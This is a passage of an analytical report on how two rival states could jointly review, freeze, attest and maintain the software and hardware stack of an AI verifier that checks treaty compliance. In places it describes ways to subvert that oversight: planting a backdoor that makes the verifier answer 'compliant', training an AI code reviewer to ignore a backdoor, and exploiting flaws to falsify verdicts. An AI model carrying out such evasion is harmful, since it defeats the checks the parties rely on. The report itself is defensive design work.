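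At the same rate, formally verifying the 57,000 lines of Gramine-TDX would take about 130 person-years, and verifying the TDX version of Linux would take about 4,700. These estimates are crude, because later projects could save work by reusing tools, while large programs could require more work because they have more interactions to verify. Formal verification is therefore practical for two states only after they have deleted or confined most of the code.

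The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. A proof also covers only the version it was written for. *Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security* (2022) describes a modified seL4 that handles signals from processor cores outside its control, but leaves verifying the modified kernel to future work.

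seL4 could keep the AI verifier's engine, driver and network software in separate compartments, but even an unmodified seL4 would not make the verifier's GPU stack trustworthy. NVIDIA's modules are written for Linux, so one compartment would have to contain Linux and the driver, and the training records would pass through it. The seL4 proof would limit what that compartment could do to the others, but it would not show that the compartment handled the records correctly.

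AI may reduce the labour of formal verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that progress in AI could make it cheaper and extend it to more software. AutoVerus, a research tool published in 2025, uses language models to write proofs about Rust programs and succeeded on more than 90% of 150 benchmark tasks. Most of those tasks were short functions, which are far easier to verify than an operating system.

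AI-written proofs suit X and Y unusually well because a small program can check every step. If X's AI system wrote a proof, Y could run the checker itself and would not need to trust X or its AI. Both states would still have to read the specification, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would not help them. They could specify what a matrix multiplication or a memory manager should do, but nobody can yet specify when a language model should answer "compliant".

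### AI-driven rewriting

AI systems can also rewrite code in a safer language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. About 64 copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked in parallel, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three experienced engineers would have needed about a year.

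At least two Claude instances that had not written the code checked each change for faults. Before the merge, the Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each major platform. Willison (2026) found in July that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already included the Rust version.

The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code carried out a necessary step inside a check. The Rust version used a type of check that the compiler removes from released programs, so the step ran in testing but not in the release. These were honest mistakes in a program with an unusually thorough test suite. Tests would be much less likely to catch a function planted to activate only when given a secret phrase.

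The Bun rewrite is evidence that AI can now rewrite a large program quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether X and Y could trust the result. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so the account isn't independent. The rewrite also did not make the program smaller. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, though Sumner may have counted differently.

Only about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler does not enforce memory safety, so reviewers looking for memory errors could concentrate on those blocks and on the C and C++ code that Bun still uses. They would still have to check all the code for logical errors and backdoors.

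X and Y could use the same method to cut a kernel or an engine down to what the AI verifier needs. Neither would want to rely on a rewrite by an AI model that the other controls, unless the rewrite came with proofs or a full review.

### Hardware simple enough to inspect

All the measures so far leave a modern processor in the TCB, with its billions of transistors and closed microcode. Researchers in nuclear disarmament have tried to remove the processor too. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host country will not reveal the design. An information barrier therefore measures the object's radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host fears that the device will leak the design, and the inspector fears that its answer is rigged. As Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019), a host who controls everything "can design a machine that always gives you a green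 light".

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the whole circuit and built working copies from individual transistors. The chip dates from the 1970s, so its designers could hardly have hidden a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. The prototype's software takes up about 4,000 bytes.

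The machine records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 bins, and compares the counts Mᵢ with the counts Tᵢ from a trusted reference object:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

If each reference bin holds 20,000 counts and each measured bin is off by 200, each bin contributes 200² / 20,000 = 2, and the total is 24. If each is off by 500, the total is 150. The researchers arbitrarily set a limit of 100 for their demonstration, so an object with the first total passes and one with the second fails. In their tests, the machine clearly separated 150 measurements of a cobalt source from 150 with a weak caesium source added. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. They did not test real warheads, and the prototype still needed some modern parts, such as a high-voltage supply.

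Running the computation on a 6502 processor leaves two parties with almost nothing to review, and it protects both secrecy and the correctness of the answer. It doesn't work for large models, because they need too much arithmetic and memory. The 6502 runs at one million cycles per second and has no multiplication instruction. If multiplying two small numbers and adding the result takes 100 cycles, a model with 70 billion weights needs 7 trillion cycles per token, or about 81 days. The weights would also fill more than a million times the memory the processor can address.

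Faster hardware would not solve the whole problem. Kütt and Glaser could reduce their question to 12 subtractions and a threshold that two governments could negotiate, but X and Y want an AI verifier because they cannot write a formula that decides whether a training run has broken the agreement.

A very simple chip could still help by sitting on the only cable leaving the AI verifier's machine, accepting one of two words, and releasing it at a fixed time each day. The AI verifier could then no longer leak secrets through the timing of its answers. The chip would also need to check the attestation reports that leave the machine, because a malicious guest could hide data in the field it fills in. X could then rely on a few thousand bytes of code for much of its secrecy. Y would gain nothing, because the verdict would still come from the large machine.

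### One stack before and after

The table applies these measures to the AI verifier's stack, counting what Y has to trust for a correct verdict. It omits sandboxes because they don't help make the verdict correct. The first column of figures is for the stack from the previous section. The second is for a stack that keeps the GPU but uses a trimmed Linux and a small inference engine, and the last is for one that runs on the CPU alone. Nobody seems to have built either of the smaller stacks for this purpose.

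| | Conventional stack | Trimmed, with GPU | Processor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | 2.05 million lines (2024) | 1.07 million (estimate, from Firecracker's kernel in 2024) | 57,000 (Gramine-TDX, 2024) |
| NVIDIA's open modules | 1.17 million (2025) | 1.17 million (2025) | None |
| Engine and framework | 2.51 million for PyTorch (2025); vLLM not counted | 5,000 (estimate) | 1,000 (*llama2.c*) |
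| C library | 100,000 (low estimate) | 100,000 (estimate) | 100,000 (estimate) |
| Total | 5.8 million | 2.3 million | 158,000 |
| NVIDIA's closed code | Firmware, CUDA driver, cuBLAS, cuDNN | Firmware, CUDA driver | None |
| Speed with 70 billion weights | Full GPU speed | Probably similar for single requests | At most 7 tokens per second (estimate) |

The processor, its microcode, the TDX module, the virtual firmware and the weights are the same in each case, so the table omits them.

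Trimming the stack while keeping the GPU removes 60% of the lines, but most of the remaining code is NVIDIA's driver and Linux. At the invented rate of one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, the expected number of flaws falls from 58 to 23, which would hardly hinder a state looking for one. Without the GPU, the stack shrinks to 158,000 lines, the expected number falls to 1.6, and the chance of having no flaws rises to about 21%. At that size, a full review by both states also becomes realistic, and formal verification of the most sensitive parts might too.

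Whether the loss of speed is acceptable depends on how much the AI verifier has to read. At seven tokens per second, one server would take four and a half years to read a billion tokens of records, and a hundred servers would take about 16 days. The data for a large training run can be trillions of tokens, so the AI verifier would have to check a sample of records that X can't predict.

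## How two distrustful parties could review and freeze the code

However small X and Y make the AI verifier, they still have to agree on one exact version of it and keep their secrets away from every other version. They can do this by combining the methods described so far, though nobody seems to have published a case of two governments carrying out the whole procedure:

1. **Agree on the contents.** X and Y draw up a list that fixes the commit of every piece of source code, the hash of every closed binary and of the model's weights, the compilers, the configuration and the permitted hardware. Each state archives a copy of everything on the list.
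2. **Review separately.** Each state's reviewers read the source in their own country with their own tools. The two teams exchange findings at an agreed time.
3. **Repair.** The states fix the problems and review the changes until neither objects.
4. **Build separately.** Each state compiles the agreed source on its own machines.
5. **Compare hashes.** If the results differ, the states look for the cause or repeat the build together.
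6. **Sign the reference values.** Each state computes the register values that an honest machine should report. Both sign a statement containing these values, the permitted firmware versions and an expiry date.
7. **Check the machine.** X's staff start it. Each state sends a nonce, and its own appraiser compares the report with the signed values.
8. **Release the secrets.** If the report matches, each state sends the machine what it needs to begin work.

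One of those secrets can be the key to the model's weights. Suppose the states encrypt the weights with a key k and split it so that

k = k_X ⊕ k_Y,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If X's share is 0110 and Y's is 1011, the key is 1101. X's share alone tells X nothing about the key, because each of the 16 possible values of Y's share would give a different one. A real key would have 256 bits. Each state encrypts its share with the public key in the attestation report, so only the approved guest can put the shares together.

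If the two states split the key that decrypts the AI verifier's weights, X can't run a private copy of the verifier and feed it doctored records until it outputs "compliant". This works only if neither state has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, so they would have to test the model at a site that both guard.

### Options for closed components

For NVIDIA's firmware and CUDA libraries, X and Y could use the arrangement described earlier for secret source code, in which their reviewers read the code in a guarded building and an attested build links it to the binary. NVIDIA would give up valuable secrets, though Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology, so disclosure may do less harm. They also mention technology that could check a design without revealing it, but X and Y couldn't start with this because they could rely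 on it only if it ran on a system they already trusted.

Baker and colleagues also propose a way for the two states to produce their own reference values if they distrust the chip designer's. The states would jointly emulate the start-up of a compliant machine inside a confidential computing environment and record the resulting hashes as reference values, without exposing private code to either side.

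For an NVIDIA GPU, states X and Y would first need fuller documentation of which bytes the hardware hashes. A cruder option is to buy GPUs of the same model through several channels, start them with both states present and compare all 64 measurement records. The states would then have their own list of expected values, but they still wouldn't know whether the firmware was harmless.

| Option | What X and Y gain | What they still have to trust |
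|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in a guarded building | Reviewers can read the source | The link from that source to the binary, unless they watch or attest the build |
| Joint reference values | They can detect a change of firmware without relying on the vendor's list | The firmware itself, including its honesty about its own hash |
| Replacement, for example with a small engine on an ordinary processor | The closed component leaves the TCB | The replacement |

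Firmware that measures itself could hide its own alterations. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and scanning the memory that holds the start-up code. This destroys the sampled chips, so X and Y would have to judge the chips they use from the sample.

### Review certificates

A review is more useful to others if they can see who did it and what it covered. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes that reviewers, called certifiers, sign a certificate identifying themselves and the component they reviewed. Reporting certifiers describe the scope of their review and all their findings. Alerting certifiers look for individual flaws and, after a repair, issue another certificate with their opinion of the repair.

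The framework has three levels. At level 1, the code owner's own reviewers read the source and sign an endorsement of the binary's hash. Level 2 adds third parties with special access, who review the source and build the binary themselves. At level 3, anyone can review the source. The joint procedure resembles level 2, with X and Y as third-party certifiers of code from companies such as NVIDIA.

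According to the framework, independent certifiers will probably have stronger reasons to be thorough because they don't answer to the code owner. Y's reviewers are independent of X, but they might find a flaw that leaks X's secrets and keep quiet about it. X therefore shouldn't treat a clean certificate from Y as evidence that its secrets are safe.

A useful certificate would name the source hash and the security properties under review, separate the files that people read in full from those that only a tool scanned, and list every unresolved problem. A neutral government could issue another certificate. Baker and colleagues expect the state under inspection to trust a neutral party's good faith more readily, but neutral parties take longer to organise and lack a major power's intelligence services.

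Publishing the code would let many more people review it, but it would also help a state that wanted to deceive the AI verifier. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential. For example, X and Y could publish their operating system and build tools and keep the model and its tests private.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The closest precedent is probably the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. Britain's telecoms operators were using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe. Huawei owned the centre, but the people who worked there needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services.

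The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the HCSEC Oversight Board and a senior Huawei executive was its deputy chair, but the members unanimously agreed on its highly critical 2019 report (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). Some other governments got less access. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei's newer laboratories in Germany and Belgium admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies.

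Both sides had to approve the building. British security teams checked that it was secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who had completed 39 product evaluations that year and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. They used tools that scanned all of the code, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) said that they could not analyse the equipment effectively without them.

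For years, the centre could not show that the source it examined was the source of the programs running in British networks.

| Date | Progress in matching source to binary |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei has delivered only part of the source |
| December 2016 | Huawei promises the full source and its build environments |
| December 2017 | Huawei has redelivered the source for all products previously sent to the centre |
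| 2018 report | One of four trial products builds repeatably |
| 2019 report | No British operator has been able to deploy that version, and checks on the other trial products are unfinished |
| 2020 report | The centre has verified eight product builds |
| 2021 report | Eight builds met the standard during 2020, and Huawei has promised the same for all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020 |

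The 2011 attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. After Huawei redelivered its source, the HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2018 that every new package contained more code.

Even with the full source, the builds were hard to repeat. In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board attributed this to leftovers from earlier builds on the build machines, some compilers that gave varying results, and components that differed significantly despite having the same version number. X and Y need identical bytes, but the centre accepted a binary "equivalent to", though not necessarily identical with, Huawei's release, as long as it could explain the differences.

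By 2020 the centre could make the match for particular products, but the board called this a "bespoke project" and doubted it would last. Matching also did not improve the code. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020, although Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year.

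The 2019 report did not confirm that Huawei's technology had no backdoors, although Huawei (2019) claimed it did. The report said that Britain's cyber security agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects reviewers had found. But the report also said that nobody could yet be confident that the deployed programs came from the code the centre had examined, so it could hardly have ruled out a backdoor in them.

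X and Y should be able to match their builds much faster than the Huawei centre did. They can choose tools that give repeatable results from the start, while the centre had to untangle someone else's existing build system. They also have only one product to deal with. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of a single 5G base station because four operators were using different ones.

The political problems could easily recur. The centre normally reported a flaw to the British government, the operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it withheld the full details of one flaw from Huawei so that Britain could protect its networks first. That was sensible, but Y might likewise withhold the details of a flaw in the AI verifier in order to exploit it.

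A third country can interfere too. US sanctions on Huawei also applied to the centre and delayed its purchases of testing tools until the centre moved to a new company in November 2020. In July 2020, after the US tightened its rules, Britain's cyber security agency advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it worried that the new rules would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about those products. X and Y could face the same problem if their GPUs came from a country outside the agreement.

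### The effort of reading everything

Suppose the complete stack has 10 million lines and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. One full reading takes

10,000,000 ÷ 200 = 50,000 hours,

or about 28 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. X and Y each have to spend this much, since neither can rely on the other's review.

A 2009 study by Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk gives some support for the rate of 200 lines an hour. It used data from a course in which programmers reviewed their own small programs, and reviews at that rate or slower found more than half of the defects. Someone looking for sabotage in a stranger's kernel would surely have to read more slowly, so the table also gives the effort at an assumed 50 lines an hour. The smaller stacks are described in the previous section.

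| Stack | Lines | Person-years at 200 lines an hour | Person-years at 50 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large example | 10 million | 28 | 111 |
| Conventional | 5.8 million | 16 | 64 |
| Trimmed, with GPU | 2.3 million | 6.4 | 26 |
| Processor only | 158,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A team the size of the Huawei centre's could read 10 million lines in about nine months at the faster rate, or three years at the slower one, if everyone did nothing else. A major state can afford that, but it might have more trouble finding people with both the rare skills and the security clearance needed. Clearance typically took six months at the Huawei centre.

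Removing duplicate code first would save a lot of this effort. In one version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations, the centre found 70 full and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. X and Y should search for known flaws automatically before paying anyone to look for new ones.

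### Planted flaws

The parties can pay to have every line of the code read, but the reviewers may still miss a planted flaw. Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, a saboteur chooses where the flaw goes, and can also split it between several files that look harmless separately or make it respond only to a secret input. The XZ Utils attacker hid code in what looked like test data.

A skillfully planted flaw also looks like an honest mistake. In 2003 somebody added two lines to a public copy of the Linux source. The lines seemed to check whether a program was running with the administrator's privileges, but they used one equals sign instead of two, so they granted those privileges. The developers caught the change because the copy no longer matched the main repository, not because a reviewer had spotted the missing character.

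A deliberate flaw can look like ordinary bad practice. The HCSEC Oversight Board described an example in Huawei's code. The source called a copying function with "SAFE" in its name and gave it the size of the destination, so that it could avoid writing past the end. But a macro, a rule that replaces one piece of code with another before compilation, discarded the size and called the unsafe version. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad coding practice, but it did not accuse them of sabotage. A reviewer who finds something similar in the AI verifier may be unable to tell whether it is sabotage or bad practice.

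A saboteur can also test flaws against a review tool before planting one. Suppose the tool catches 90% of the flaws that X's programmers can devise, and X has a copy of it. If X tries 20 flaws and the tool's successes are independent, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. X therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one flaw to plant that the tool misses. For this reason, Y should keep some of its review methods secret.

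### When two reviews are better than one

If X's reviewers miss a flaw with probability q_X and Y's miss it with probability q_Y, the chance that both miss it is

q_X q_Y + ρ √(q_X(1 − q_X) q_Y(1 − q_Y)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With independent reviewers ρ is zero, and the chance is simply the product. Two teams that each miss half of the flaws would then miss a quarter between them. If ρ is 0.6, they miss 40%. If they always miss the same flaws, the second review adds nothing.

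Reviewers with similar training and tools are likely to overlook similar things. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment studied people writing code, but people reviewing it could make overlapping mistakes too. X and Y could reduce this overlap by using different methods. For example, X's team might trace every input from the host while Y's team tries to prove properties of the memory manager.

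None of this helps against a flaw that one of the two states planted. X's reviewers won't report X's own backdoor, so the chance of missing it is q_Y, however good X's team is. Y likewise has little reason to report a flaw that only hurts X. The second review mainly protects against honest mistakes and outside vendors. Each state should therefore spend most of its effort on the flaws that would hurt it, which means leaks for X and false verdicts for Y.

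### AI reviewers

AI systems could make review much cheaper. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help and combined language models with established methods such as fuzzing. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. Across 54 million lines of code, the systems found 54 of these flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

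To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. This kept out false alarms, but it also limited the test to flaws whose effects a standard detector could flag, such as writing outside the permitted memory. A backdoor that changes "non-compliant" to "compliant" causes no crash, so the detector wouldn't flag it.

Without such a filter, false alarms can outnumber real findings. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux's file-sharing code that contained a flaw he already knew about. In 100 runs, the model found the flaw eight times and produced 28 false reports. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but it also found a serious flaw he hadn't known about.

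If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 36 independent runs would have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. They would also produce about ten false reports, a manageable number for people to check for one small piece of code. Both results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, which may partly explain the recent jump in known Linux vulnerabilities.

Cheaper searches let X and Y each run many of them before the freeze and repair the flaws they find, so a review that once took dozens of person-years may become affordable even for a small country. But a rival can keep searching the frozen code with every new model, so rapid progress in AI shortens the time for which a freeze is safe. X and Y should repeat their own searches whenever a much better model appears, and a state with weaker AI than its rival should press for a smaller stack.

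The states must also decide which reviewing AI to trust. Y can use a finding from X's AI if it comes with an input that triggers the flaw, since Y can try the input itself. But Y can't rely on X's AI when it reports no flaws, because X could have trained it to ignore a particular backdoor. Each state should therefore run its own AI reviewer on its own machines, where it doesn't need attestation to know what is running. Each state can also test its reviewer by planting flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewer finds, though this measures only how well the reviewer finds flaws of that kind.

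AI reviewers might also make it easier for vendors to disclose closed code. Baker and colleagues point out that operators can wipe an AI auditor's memory after it has seen confidential information, which they can't do with a person. NVIDIA might prefer to show its source code to an AI that reports only flaws and is then erased. Before they could rely on the review, X, Y and NVIDIA would have to agree on a machine they all trust to run the AI.

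### What a freeze fixes

Let F be the list of reference values and permitted hardware that both states have signed. Under a freeze, a state accepts a verdict only if

- a fresh attestation report comes with it,
- every measurement and setting in the report matches F, and
- F has not expired.

F changes only when both states sign a replacement. F has to contain hashes because components can have the same version number but different contents. Some of Huawei's components did, and they would all have passed a check of version numbers.

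After the code is frozen, the machine still receives training records, nonces, the time and the chip makers' lists of revoked certificates, all of which change. Reviewers should treat each of these inputs as a possible way to attack the frozen code.

The two states also need a way to end a freeze quickly. Once X and Y have released their key shares, a running machine has the complete key in its memory, and neither state can take its share back. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* suggests short-lived endorsements, which lapse unless the signer renews them. If F expires every week, either state can withdraw its approval by not signing again. The machine may keep running after that, but neither state has to accept its verdicts.

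### An urgent fix

Suppose F has been in force for a year when a researcher publishes a flaw in the inference engine. A crafted training record can exploit it to take control of the engine. Someone has written a fix that changes 300 lines. X and Y have three options:

| Option | Effect on X | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the known-vulnerable version | Its secrets depend on the sandbox around the engine | X can falsify verdicts |
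| Stop the AI verifier | Its secrets are safe | It gets no verdicts |
| Admit the fix after reviewing only the changes | It risks a new flaw that leaks secrets | It risks a new flaw that falsifies verdicts |

Continuing to inspect with the flawed verifier is bad for Y, because X supplies the training records and could use them to exploit the flaw. Pausing inspection is better for Y, but X may use the pause to break the agreement. If a pause had no drawback for X, X would also have a reason to save up flaws and reveal one whenever it wanted to avoid inspection. The agreement should therefore require X to preserve its records under both states' seals during any pause, so that the repaired verifier can check them later.

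At 50 lines an hour, one person can review 300 lines of changes in six hours. Reading another 3,000 lines of surrounding code takes 60 person-hours, which ten reviewers can finish in a day. Reviewing the whole conventional stack again would take each state 64 person-years.

A fix can introduce a new problem. In 2019 Huawei repaired serious vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment, and the HCSEC Oversight Board found that the repair had added a command for switching off other protections. A reviewer who read only the changes would have had a good chance of noticing the new command. They would be less likely to notice a change that is harmless on its own but makes older code unsafe, so reviewers should also read the code that calls the changed functions.

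This approach works only if the changes are small and the source is readable. Huawei's patches were often so large that each operator's version needed its own analysis. A fix to NVIDIA's closed libraries would be even harder to review, because X and Y couldn't read the changes.

Another option in the framework is to release a fix at once, with a signed promise to review it by a certain date. Y might accept the unreviewed fix for a week, since it could have the records checked again, but X could not undo a leak.

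It is probably best to stop immediately, review the changes within a few days and then check the stored records. X and Y could stop less often if they approved a reduced version and signed its reference values in advance. They could then switch to that version if a flaw affected an optional feature it left out.

### The vendor's power over a freeze

Even if X and Y agree to change nothing, the chip maker can still sign new firmware that the hardware will accept. If the chip maker is in X, X could order it to sign a malicious version and install it on the machine. The freeze would reveal this if the hardware reported the new firmware's hash accurately. On an NVIDIA GPU, however, NVIDIA's own firmware reports that hash, so Y could not be sure it was accurate.

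Baker and colleagues recognise that an untrusted chip designer could abuse its signing authority. They suggest that states will need a secure way to revoke the designer's keys, and note that cryptographic systems commonly allow this. But they discuss revocation only in general terms, and it isn't clear who would control it. If the designer does, the problem remains. X and Y would need hardware that accepts only firmware that both have signed, and no GPU maker seems to sell that.

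A vendor can also disrupt the freeze by withdrawing approval. NVIDIA could revoke a GPU's certificate or stop supplying reference values for the frozen release, and an appraiser that relied on NVIDIA's servers would then reject the machine. X and Y can keep their own signed copies of the reference values so that they don't automatically depend on the vendor. But they shouldn't ignore a revocation, because it may mean somebody has stolen a key. They could treat it like an urgent flaw and stop the verifier until both have examined the vendor's reasons.

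### Replacing worn-out hardware

Even if no flaw appears and the vendor cooperates, GPUs break. If the replacement is a newer model, it will usually need a newer driver release, and therefore another review. X and Y can postpone this by buying spare GPUs before the freeze begins.

Suppose the AI verifier uses eight GPUs and each has a 9% chance of failing in a year, an assumed rate. Over five years, the states should expect about

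8 × 0.09 × 5 = 3.6

failures. If failures are independent, eight spares would be enough with a probability of almost 99%. The states should buy them all at once, take a random sample apart for inspection and store the rest under joint seal, because spares that X bought later could be altered ones.

Software support can end before the hardware is due to be retired. Many Huawei circuit boards in British networks used an old operating system from another company, although mainstream support for it would end in 2020, before the products were due to be retired. Huawei took 18 months to begin repairs after Britain's cyber security agency pointed out the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards, and a quarter still needed work at the end of 2020. X and Y have far fewer machines to replace, but they may need a year or more to review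 the new software, so they should start on the next version soon after they freeze the current one.
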